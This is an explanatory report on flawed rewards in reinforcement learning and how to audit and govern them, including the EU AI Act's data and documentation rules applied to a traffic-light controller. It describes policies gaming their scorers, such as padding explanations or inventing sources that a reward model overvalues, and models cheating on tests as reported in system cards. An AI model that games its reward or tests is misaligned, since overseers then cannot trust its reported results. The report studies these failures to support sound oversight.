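The example of the four phone-reception spots showed that finding the best choice depends on which option a predictor rates highest, not on the predictor's average accuracy. Barto and Dietterich define the regret of a choice as the best possible reward minus the reward it earns. Regret therefore depends on which responses the policy chooses, whereas validation error averages over the responses in the data.

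Suppose a policy writes three kinds of response. Most are ordinary and worth 0.5. One in ten is excellent and worth 0.9. One in 10,000 contains a convincing invented source and is worth 0, but the reward model scores it 1. The model scores the other two kinds correctly.

If the validation responses come from this policy, the average error is 0.0001. The model can misrank only pairs that contain the invented source, so it ranks at least 99.98% of pairs correctly. A validation set of 5,000 pairs would contain about one response with the invented source, and would have a 37% chance of containing none.

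Suppose a developer trains the policy to maximise the reward model's score minus a KL penalty with weight β. Under the best policy for this objective, the probability of each response is its starting probability times exp(score/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

| Penalty weight β | Average score from the reward model | Average true value | Responses with an invented source |
|---|---|---|---|
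| Before training | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.2% |
| 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 13% |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 96% |

Training works well with the strongest penalty, and the error hardly matters. With the weakest, the policy almost always invents a source, and its regret is 0.86 out of a possible 0.9. The reward model and its validation accuracy are the same in every row, so a validation score cannot show that a reward model is safe to optimise without a limit on how far the policy can move.

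The developer is more likely to find the problem by reading the highest-scoring responses. In 10,000 responses from the starting policy, there is a 63% chance that at least one has an invented source, and it would rank at the top. Reading ten responses at random would have only a 0.1% chance of finding one. The developer can also collect new human judgements of responses from the trained policy, where the mistake is no longer rare.

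### What reward-model benchmarks predict

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a public benchmark. An early one, RewardBench, tested whether models preferred the better of two responses. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models, higher RewardBench scores went with worse results after training. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

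*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are previously unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six categories, a reward model has to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the model avoids strongly preferring one right answer to another. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original.

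The new benchmark is good at predicting how well a reward model performs in one use, picking the best response from a set. The researchers had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to each question from seven other tests. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its picks was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship.

The benchmark was much less informative about reinforcement learning. The researchers used 17 of the reward models to train a policy with PPO. Before training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The benchmark could identify poor reward models, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on it all produced policies that averaged around 60 on the nine tests. Some reward models with top benchmark scores produced much worse policies. This happened when the reward model and the policy came from different base models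 or were trained on different kinds of prompt.

Picking from 16 responses puts little pressure on the reward model. In the example above, only 0.16% of such groups would contain an invented source, whereas reinforcement learning can make a rare response common. This may explain part of the difference, but it does not explain why the match between the reward model and the policy matters so much. The researchers recommend copying the method used to train a high-scoring reward model, not using the model itself. The PPO results come from one starting policy and from the best checkpoint in each set of runs, so typical results were probably somewhat lower.

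*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason why accuracy can be a poor guide. Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks responses, but training speed also depends on how far apart it scores them. Suppose a policy writes a good response half the time and a bad one otherwise. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.50, and another scores them 1 and 0. Both are perfectly accurate, but the first produces a policy gradient a hundredth the size of the second's.

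Razin and colleagues measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the policy's own responses to a prompt. They prove that if the average variance at the start of training is V, the time needed to improve the policy by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as V^(−1/3). Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore raises this minimum time about tenfold.

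They also prove, for a simplified policy with a separate logit for each response, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets nearly every pair wrong. A reward model can get nearly every pair wrong and still score the best response highest, as Barto and Dietterich's argument requires. For example, if there are 1,000 possible responses, a model that puts the best one far above the rest but gets every other pair wrong has an accuracy of only 0.2%.

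Multiplying every score by 100 would also raise the variance, so the researchers put reward models on a common scale before comparing them. A reward model needs to separate the responses that a particular policy is likely to write. It may do this for one policy and not for another, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. Razin and colleagues report that experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters support the theory. In some of them, training on a proxy with higher variance led to better results than training on the true reward.

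However, a reward model whose scores have high variance is not necessarily a good one. The reward model that overvalued invented sources would give responses containing them much higher scores than other responses once the policy began to write them.

### Auditing a scorer before training

Developers can also look for faults in a scorer before any policy learns from it. An audit by Rajan found that 28.5% of the tasks in SWE-benchVerified, a widely used set of real software bugs, accept at least one incorrect repair, even though the tests come from real projects and people had checked the benchmark. The share of passes that are wrong may be different, because a policy may never write those incorrect repairs.

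In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, which cites this audit, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what a policy would learn from a faulty scorer. They needed a task where they could calculate the true reward, so they used rules that allow or block an AI agent's actions. Each decision depends on ten features, such as which tool the agent wants to use and what role the user has. There are only 124,416 possible combinations, so a program can work out exactly which features determined each decision.

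The policy had to explain a decision by citing the features behind it. The true reward combined precision, the share of cited features that mattered, with recall, the share of features that mattered that the policy cited. If three features determine a decision, citing exactly those three earns 1, while citing them along with five irrelevant ones earns about 0.55.

The researchers then built faulty scorers and tested them on explanations of known quality. They measured selection error, the probability that a scorer prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. They also recorded whether each scorer rated explanations too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic). They then used each scorer to train a policy with 4 billion parameters, which had a true score of 0.731 before this training. Where the table shows two final scores, they come from two runs.

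| Scorer | Selection error before training | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.043 | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Rewards recall but not precision | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Checks only that the cited features are enough to determine the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
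| Checks only the decision itself | 0.504 | 0.714 |

The policy learned to pad its explanations when trained with either of the two scorers that ignored irrelevant features. One of these scorers checked whether the cited features were enough. In one run with it, the reward on held-out cases reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. Random misreading weakened learning but did not lead the policy to a particular exploit.

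The scorer that checked only the decision had the highest selection error but did less damage than some others. Nearly every response got the decision right and earned the same reward, so 137 of the 150 training steps produced no update. The researchers therefore combine selection error with a short trial run that measures how often rewards differ within a group.

In the first set of runs, damage was roughly proportional to selection error multiplied by the share of steps that produced an update. It was 2.3 times as large for optimistic scorers as for pessimistic ones. A pessimistic scorer mostly wastes good attempts, while an optimistic one can reward bad behaviour that the policy can learn. The paper cites work by Mitsuhashi and colleagues that seems to disagree, since it found that wrongly rejecting answers did more harm than wrongly accepting them. But the errors in that work were random,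 so the policy could not learn to exploit them consistently.

The researchers fitted this relationship after the first runs, so their replication with other software and models is the better test. The scorer that encouraged padding did some damage in all ten new runs, and clearly more than chance in seven. But the damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original runs, and none of the explanations they tested accounted for the difference. The audit therefore predicts the kind of failure better than its severity.

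The researchers informally expected the policy to exploit a language-model scorer because it gave generous scores at the start of training. The audit instead found the scorer slightly pessimistic, with a selection error of only 0.090. The trained policy scored 0.865, about the same as with the exact scorer, although this was a single run.

The choice of measure also matters in the final test. When the researchers tried their policies on real access rules, the one that had learned to pad got the highest overall score, 0.779, because it cited nearly everything and so rarely missed a reason. But its precision tied for the lowest. A developer who looked only at the overall score would have chosen the padding policy.

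This kind of audit also depends on its examples. The researchers included padded explanations and so discovered that some scorers failed to penalise padding. Developers will not include a trick they have not thought of, and a capable policy may find one that nobody expected. Auditing the scorer before training can therefore prevent known failures, but developers still have to audit the policy's outputs during training.

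## What governance of a reward specification requires

Someone must run the audits and held-out tests described so far, and someone must have the authority to change the scorer when an audit or test reveals a fault. Laws and standards for building AI systems mostly concern data sets, so it is often unclear how they apply when a formula, a test suite or a judge replaces labels.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has rules on data, but they never mention rewards. Most of the Act's requirements apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The company that develops and sells such a system, called the provider, has to meet these requirements and keep documents to prove it.

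### A traffic controller trained in simulation

Suppose a company sells a controller that decides when the traffic lights at a junction change. The company trained the controller in a simulator set up with a year of traffic counts from three cities, then tested it on recordings from a fourth. The reward is −1 per second for each waiting vehicle and −10,000 for a collision. Nobody gave the controller examples of correct decisions.

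The reward has an easily missed flaw because it counts the seconds each vehicle waits, regardless of how many people are inside. Holding up twelve cars with one person in each for 30 seconds gives a reward of −360, while holding up a bus with 50 people for 30 seconds gives only −30. The controller will therefore learn to stop the bus, although this causes about four times as many person-seconds of waiting.

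The simulator is also flawed because all its pedestrians walk at 1.2 metres per second and cross a 12-metre road in 10 seconds. A real person who walks at 0.8 metres per second would still have 4 metres to go when the lights change.

The Act's list of high-risk systems includes safety components used in managing road traffic. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law of July 2026, narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude systems that only improve performance or convenience, unless their failure would endanger health and safety. A company that sold the controller only as a way to shorten queues might try to use this exclusion, but a fault that gave crossing streams of traffic a green light at the same time could kill someone. This company also advertises that its controller prevents collisions, so it would have little chance of avoiding the high-risk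 rules.

### Whether simulated experience counts as training data

The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines training data as data used to train a system "through fitting its learnable parameters". The simulator produced millions of records of the traffic, the controller's choice and the reward, and the company used them to adjust the controller's network. These records seem to fit the definition. The formula behind the rewards is harder to classify, because it is a rule for producing data.

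Validation data are data used to evaluate the trained system and to tune its "non-learnable parameters and its learning process". The controller does not learn the penalty of 10,000 for a collision, so the penalty is one of these parameters. If the engineers chose it by comparing results at several held-out junctions, the data from those junctions were validation data. The company then needs to test the controller at other junctions, because the Act requires testing data to provide an independent evaluation.

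The Act also defines performance as the system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, which depends on what the provider claims in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A higher reward on the test recordings would not show better performance in this sense. Suppose a new version of the controller saves 2,000 vehicle-seconds of waiting a day but causes one extra collision every ten days. Its reward rises by 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000 a day, although it has become worse at preventing collisions.

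### Applying the data rules

The European Commission's *Article 10* page contains the data rules as amended in July 2026. If a system uses "techniques involving the training of AI models with data", its provider must develop it with training, validation and testing data sets that meet certain quality criteria, "whenever such data sets are used". The amendment moved a permission to use sensitive personal data into another article, but did not clarify how the rules apply to reinforcement learning.

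Article 3 does not define "data set" in general, so the company could argue that experience a simulator generates and then discards is not a data set. The criteria would then cover only the traffic counts and the test recordings. A regulator could reply that the experience is training data by definition, however briefly the company kept it. The regulator's reading seems better, since otherwise a company could avoid the rules by deleting its data.

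Article 10(6) makes the company's reading look even odder. It applies the criteria only to testing data for systems built without training a model, such as a controller with hand-written rules. The simulator-trained controller does not qualify for this exception, because the company trained a model. But if the controller's experience is not a data set, the criteria do not cover its training, almost as if the exception applied.

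Where the criteria apply, data sets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place where the system will operate and the behaviour of the people there. Under the regulator's interpretation, a simulator without slow walkers would probably fail to meet this requirement in a city with many older residents.

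Article 10 does not settle whether a reward that misrepresents the goal is an error in the data. Suppose a car misses a cyclist by a few centimetres and the controller gets no penalty. The record is correct in the sense that the formula produced the number it was meant to produce, but a dangerous moment has been recorded as harmless.

Providers also have to manage "the relevant design choices" and how they formulate assumptions, especially about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". The rule on assumptions fits rewards well. The company assumed that a count of waiting vehicles represents delay to people, but the bus example shows that it does not. The rule on design choices is vaguer because it appears in a list of practices for governing data sets, so it may cover how the company chose its traffic counts but not how it chose the penalty for a collision.

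The rules might apply more clearly if the scorer were trained. Suppose engineers watched pairs of simulated clips, marked the safer one in each, and trained a reward model on their choices. Those choices are labels, and Article 10 explicitly covers labelling. However, the company would use them to fit the parameters of the reward model, which it never sells, rather than those of the controller. To apply Article 10, a regulator would have to treat the reward model as part of how the company trained the controller.

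Article 10 also requires providers to examine data for biases that could affect health, safety or fundamental rights, "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations". The controller could easily create such a feedback loop. If it gives the main road longer green lights, more drivers will use that road, and the next year's counts will show more traffic there. A controller retrained on those counts will make the green lights longer again. Pedestrians will have to wait longer, and some will cross on red. The duty covers that danger, but it might not cover a way of exploiting the reward that involves no such bias.

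To check the controller for bias against disabled pedestrians, the company might want records of people's disabilities. The new Article 4a allows providers to use such sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, would not work. A simulator can generate pedestrians who walk at any speed, so the company may find it hard to show that it needs the records.

### What the system is designed to optimise for

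The Act comes closest to regulating the reward in its list of technical documents, *Annex IV*, which requires a description of "what the system is designed to optimise for" (European Commission). The table applies this and related items to the controller.

| Annex IV item | What the company could write | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| What the system is designed to optimise for | The full reward formula, or just "safe and smooth traffic" | How much detail is enough |
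| The relevance of the different parameters | Why a collision costs 10,000 | Whether reward weights count as parameters |
| Key design choices and assumptions | A bus counts as one vehicle; pedestrians walk at 1.2 metres per second | Whether the simulator's settings are key choices |
| Validation and testing procedures | Which junctions the engineers used to choose the penalty, and which for the final test | Whether to include rewards they tried and rejected |
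| Why the performance metrics are appropriate | Why it counts collisions and waiting time | Whether the training reward is a performance metric |
| Foreseeable unintended outcomes | Long delays for buses | Whether to search for exploits or only list known ones |
| Pre-determined changes | Yearly retraining on new traffic counts | Whether a new reward can be a planned change |

"Safe and smooth traffic" describes the goal but not the reward, so an inspector could not use it to find the problem with the bus. The documents are meant to let authorities assess compliance, so there is a good argument that they should contain the reward formula. Even the full formula describes only what the company trained the controller to do, and the controller may have learned something else, as the CoinRun agent did.

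The documents go to authorities and to the independent bodies that assess some systems. They do not have to be public. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form.

A provider also has to know when a change requires a fresh assessment. Under the Act, a change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the intended purpose. If the company retrains the controller to count people instead of vehicles, the intended purpose stays the same, but the change could affect compliance because the controller will behave differently at every junction. The company could reduce the doubt by describing in advance which weights it may change, within what limits and after which tests.

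Companies sometimes use rewards written by others. According to Epoch AI's interviews, AI developers buy many environments and graders from start-ups. The amended Act requires a written agreement between a provider and anyone who supplies tools or components "used or integrated in a high-risk AI system", so that the provider gets the information it needs. A purchased simulator shapes the controller but is not part of it, so the supplier could argue that the duty does not apply. Free and open-source tools are mostly exempt.

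The amendment includes a code for systems that "learn from their environment", one of the codes that describe which technologies an assessment body is competent to assess. This code could help a provider find an assessor who understands reinforcement learning, but it adds no duty concerning rewards. It is unclear whether the code covers a controller that stopped learning before it went on sale.

The Act regulates general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, in a separate chapter, with their own documentation list in Annex XI. Annex IV alone therefore does not determine what developers of these models must record about rewards.

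### When the rules apply

The European Union postponed the high-risk requirements because standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements were due to apply to systems like the traffic controller from 2 August 2026, and now apply from 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems covered by EU product safety law, the date is 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market have longer to comply. If the company sells its first controller before December 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. It must still comply by 2 August 2030, because cities will use the controller. A new reward could greatly change the controller's behaviour without changing a line of its software. The Act does not settle whether that is a significant change in design, but it would be strange for a new sensor to end the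 exemption but not a new objective.

The amendment removed machinery, including factory robots, a common use of reinforcement learning, from the products to which Article 10 applies directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the law on machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028.

### The European data standard

Technical standards could answer some of these questions. A harmonised standard is one written at the European Commission's request and listed in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities presume that a provider following such a standard meets the requirements it covers. Other providers have to describe their own solutions.

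According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial Intelligence -- Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, the planned data standard, prEN 18284, will cover training, validation and test data for any AI technology and define ways to measure qualities such as representativeness and correctness. That scope includes reinforcement learning, at least in principle.

Davenport (2025), who leads the group writing the draft, outlined it as it stood in June 2025 in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. Its main sections covered governing data sets, preparing raw data, annotating data, and releasing, maintaining and using data sets. None of the headings he listed mentioned rewards or simulators. One item, the "semantic independence" of testing data, could be useful here. For example, recordings of the same junction on two consecutive mornings are separate files but contain much the same traffic,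 so testing on one after training on the other would prove little.

Davenport said his group was not standardising the rule on sensitive data, partly because there was little earlier work to build on and the committee lacked specific knowledge. Rewards may present the same difficulty. The research in earlier sections offers checks for particular faults, but no agreed measure of how good a reward is.

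The data standard is also late. DIN, the German standards body, still listed it as a project in *Artificial Intelligence* in August 2026. The *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), from the European trade union confederation ETUC, reports that the Commission will check each standard it has requested before the public can comment on the draft. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists EN 18286, the quality management standard, as published in 2026 and the risk management standard as still in development. Quality management covers who is responsible for what and how a company controls changes, so a company could use those procedures for its rewards without waiting for the data standard.

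### ISO/IEC 5259-4

ISO/IEC's international standard *Artificial intelligence — Data quality for analytics and machine learning (ML)* (2024) already has a clause on reinforcement learning. The standard describes how an organisation should plan, evaluate and improve the quality of its data. Its fourth part, ISO/IEC 5259-4, covers supervised, unsupervised, semi-supervised and reinforcement learning, along with data analysis.

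Clause 11, on reinforcement learning, covers data requirements, planning, acquisition, preparation, provision and disposal. The part on preparation has one heading for the general process and another for recording data. Recording matters because a developer who discards the agent's experience cannot later check what the reward encouraged. No heading in the clause mentions the reward, the scorer or the simulator.

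In the final draft, the clause takes up about two pages, and the clause on labelling takes up about five. The labelling clause has headings for the labelling specification, the roles of the people involved, quality checks and the revision of faulty labels. A developer could apply the same headings to a scorer. The labelling specification would become the reward specification, and revising faulty labels would become correcting the scorer and rescoring the affected attempts.

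The standard defines data quality as meeting the organisation's own requirements in a specified context. This makes it flexible enough for reinforcement learning, but an organisation could follow the process carefully and still train on a badly chosen reward. The principles do include checking data against set targets and using adversarial tests designed to find errors.

European standards bodies adopted the document without changes in May 2025, according to the European edition, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024). It became a national standard in their member countries, but adoption alone did not create a presumption that a company following it complies with the AI Act.

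### Reward Reports

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert et al., 2022) introduces a document designed specifically for rewards. A Reward Report explains what a system optimises, why its designers chose that objective, and how both change after release. Its six sections are shown here with invented entries for the traffic controller.

| Section | What it covers | Entry for the controller |
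|---|---|---|
| System details | Owner, dates and contacts | The head of signal safety owns version 4 |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, how to measure it, and known failures | Prevent collisions, then reduce waiting per person; version 3 held up buses |
| Institutional interface | Who uses the system, whom it affects, and how they can object | The city, drivers, bus passengers and pedestrians; residents can report a junction |
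| Implementation | Reward, environment, algorithm and flow of data | The formula and its weights; simulated walking speeds of 0.6 to 1.4 metres per second |
| Evaluation | Tests, and why they are valid | Near-collisions that a separate team counted on video from a fourth city |
| System maintenance | Review dates, triggers for an update, and a log of changes | Review every six months and after any injury; version 4 counts people instead of vehicles |

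The last section is the main difference from earlier kinds of documentation. A datasheet describes where a data set came from, what it contains and how people collected it. A model card describes a trained model's intended uses and how well it performs, often for different groups of people. Both can be accurate on the day of release without explaining why version 4 of the controller treats buses differently from version 3. Gilbert and colleagues intended developers to keep updating a Reward Report for as long as the system is in use.

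Their examples cover very different systems, including Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, the game-playing program MuZero, film recommendations and traffic control. These show that the format is flexible, but the researchers wrote them as demonstrations, so they are not evidence that companies will adopt it for their products. There is better evidence that the format is needed, since nearly all the driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely left their specifications incomplete.

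Companies have reason to resist publishing such reports, because a competitor could quickly copy a reward that may have taken years to develop. A company could instead give the full report to regulators or auditors and publish only the goal, the known failures and the log of changes. Residents could then still object that the controller counts vehicles, even though they wouldn't know the exact penalty for a collision.

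Publication can also help people game a system. If a video site revealed exactly how its recommendations score a video, people would make videos to fit the formula. This is less of a problem for traffic lights, because a driver gains little from knowing how the lights are rewarded. For language models, publishing the test questions would let those questions leak into later training data. The case for showing a detail only to auditors is stronger when outsiders can gain more from knowing it.

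Writing the report takes time too, and an out-of-date report may be worse than none because people will rely on it. Developers can reduce the work by generating the technical entries from the training code. They would still have to write the reasons for each choice themselves, and those reasons would have revealed the mistaken assumption about buses.

### What AI developers publish

AI developers now publish more about how they want their models to behave than about how they score that behaviour in training. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describe the intended behaviour in detail, including how a model should handle conflicts between instructions. In the terms used earlier, they describe the designer's goal. Neither document sets out the graders, weights or mix of tasks used in training, so a reader cannot check whether the rewards match the goal.

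Some developers disclose their rewards. DeepSeek described the rules it used to score R1-Zero and the approximate number of tasks of each kind for DeepSeek-R1. Outsiders could therefore see that nothing in R1-Zero's reward discouraged it from mixing languages. Disclosure is easier when the scorer only compares answers. A company that has bought thousands of environments may have promised the sellers not to reveal them.

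Developers also publish measurements of reward hacking in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 has a section on it. Users can see from these measurements how often a model cheats on the developer's tests, which helps them decide whether to trust its code. The measurements do not show which training tasks led to the cheating, or whether the developer repaired those tasks. The rate could fall because the developer fixed its graders, or because the model now cheats in ways the tests miss.

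For each serious exploit, a developer could usefully disclose when it found the behaviour, how many tasks allowed the behaviour, what the developer changed, and how often the behaviour occurred on fresh tasks afterwards. It could do this without publishing the tasks.

### Safety cases for training

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long used safety cases. For AI, people usually discuss them for releasing a model, but a developer could also be required to make one before a training run. The Hugging Face incident happened during internal tests, so a review just before release would have come too late.

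For a coding agent, the argument might rest on three claims: that the scorer rewards correct work more than any known shortcut, that the agent cannot reach outside systems, and that staff will notice and stop the run if the agent finds a new exploit. The developer could support the first claim with an audit of the scorer, the second with an attempted break-out by security experts, and the third with a drill in which someone plants an exploit. If the drill shows that staff take two days to notice, the developer has to improve the monitoring or make the restrictions strong enough to hold for two days.

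The method makes developers state what would prove them wrong, which a checklist does not. But developers usually want the run to go ahead, so they may list the exploits they have prevented and overlook those they have not imagined. Training logs cannot show that accepted responses are correct, so an independent reviewer could ask for audited samples instead of reward curves.

A safety case for training the traffic controller would add little, because a simulated collision hurts nobody and the controller can access only the simulator. The developer would do better to work on a safety case for the first real junction.

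### Five controls and the case against requiring them

A developer can put most of this into practice with five controls.

One person should own each reward specification and have the power to stop a training run. Many of the failures described earlier began with an assumption that nobody was responsible for checking, such as OpenAI's assumption that the score in CoastRunners reflected finishing the race. The owner would approve the reward, record its assumptions and decide what to do when tests disagree. But if the law required an owner, the role could become a formality. If a model trains in thousands of environments, one person cannot understand them all, and a company may name someone who takes the blame but has no real authority.

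Developers should also give every scorer a version number and keep the old versions. Suppose a policy passes 70% of tasks, the developer adds stricter tests, and the next policy passes 65%. If the old policy passes only 55% of the stricter tests, the new one is 10 points better despite its lower score. Nobody can make that comparison without saved versions. Versioning is easy for a formula or a test suite but harder when the judge is another company's language model, which that company may change or withdraw. A strict legal duty to keep old versions could therefore stop developers from using some of the best judges.

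People who did not write the reward should evaluate the result, using a scorer that played no part in training. A separate scorer guards against the shared errors that made rubric-trained answers look better than they were. The evaluators should be different people because engineers who have spent months raising a score have reasons to believe it. If the developer later adds the separate scorer to the reward, it needs a new one for evaluation. The main objection to requiring this is that few people have the necessary skills, and a small company may have nobody outside the team who understands the system. Outside evaluators could fill the gap, but they would need access to secret material and would add little if they only reran the company's tests.

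Audits of accepted responses can catch errors that the pass rate doesn't reveal, if the labels come from outside the scorer. But a law requiring a fixed number of audits could be very expensive. At the earlier figure of 299 clean audits for each kind of task, a developer with 50 kinds would need about 5,000 hours of expert time. That might be reasonable for medical advice, but not for a program that suggests films. A rule could instead require the developer to choose a tolerable error rate, explain the choice, and audit enough responses to show that the system meets it.

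Finally, the developer should decide in advance which events will trigger a review of the reward. These could include a sudden rise in the pass rate, an unexplained gap between the training scorer and the separate one, a new exploit, or a change in where people use the system. An exploit can spread within a few rounds of training, so a review on a fixed date could come too late. But triggers also cause false alarms. If a developer monitors 20 independent measures and each has a 1% chance of a false alarm on any day, at least one false alarm will occur on about 18% of days. Staff who stop a run that often will soon ignore the alarms. If the law fixed the thresholds, companies could also adjust their training to stay just below them.

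The evidence for these controls is uneven. Experiments support audits and separate scorers, though mostly on small or artificial tasks. The case for owners, version records and triggers is based on reasoning and on experience in other kinds of engineering. This evidence favours requiring providers of high-risk systems to document the reward and show how they checked it, while letting them decide how many audits to run and what exact thresholds to set. Regulators could do much of this by confirming that "what the system is designed to optimise for" means the actual reward, including its weights and change history.
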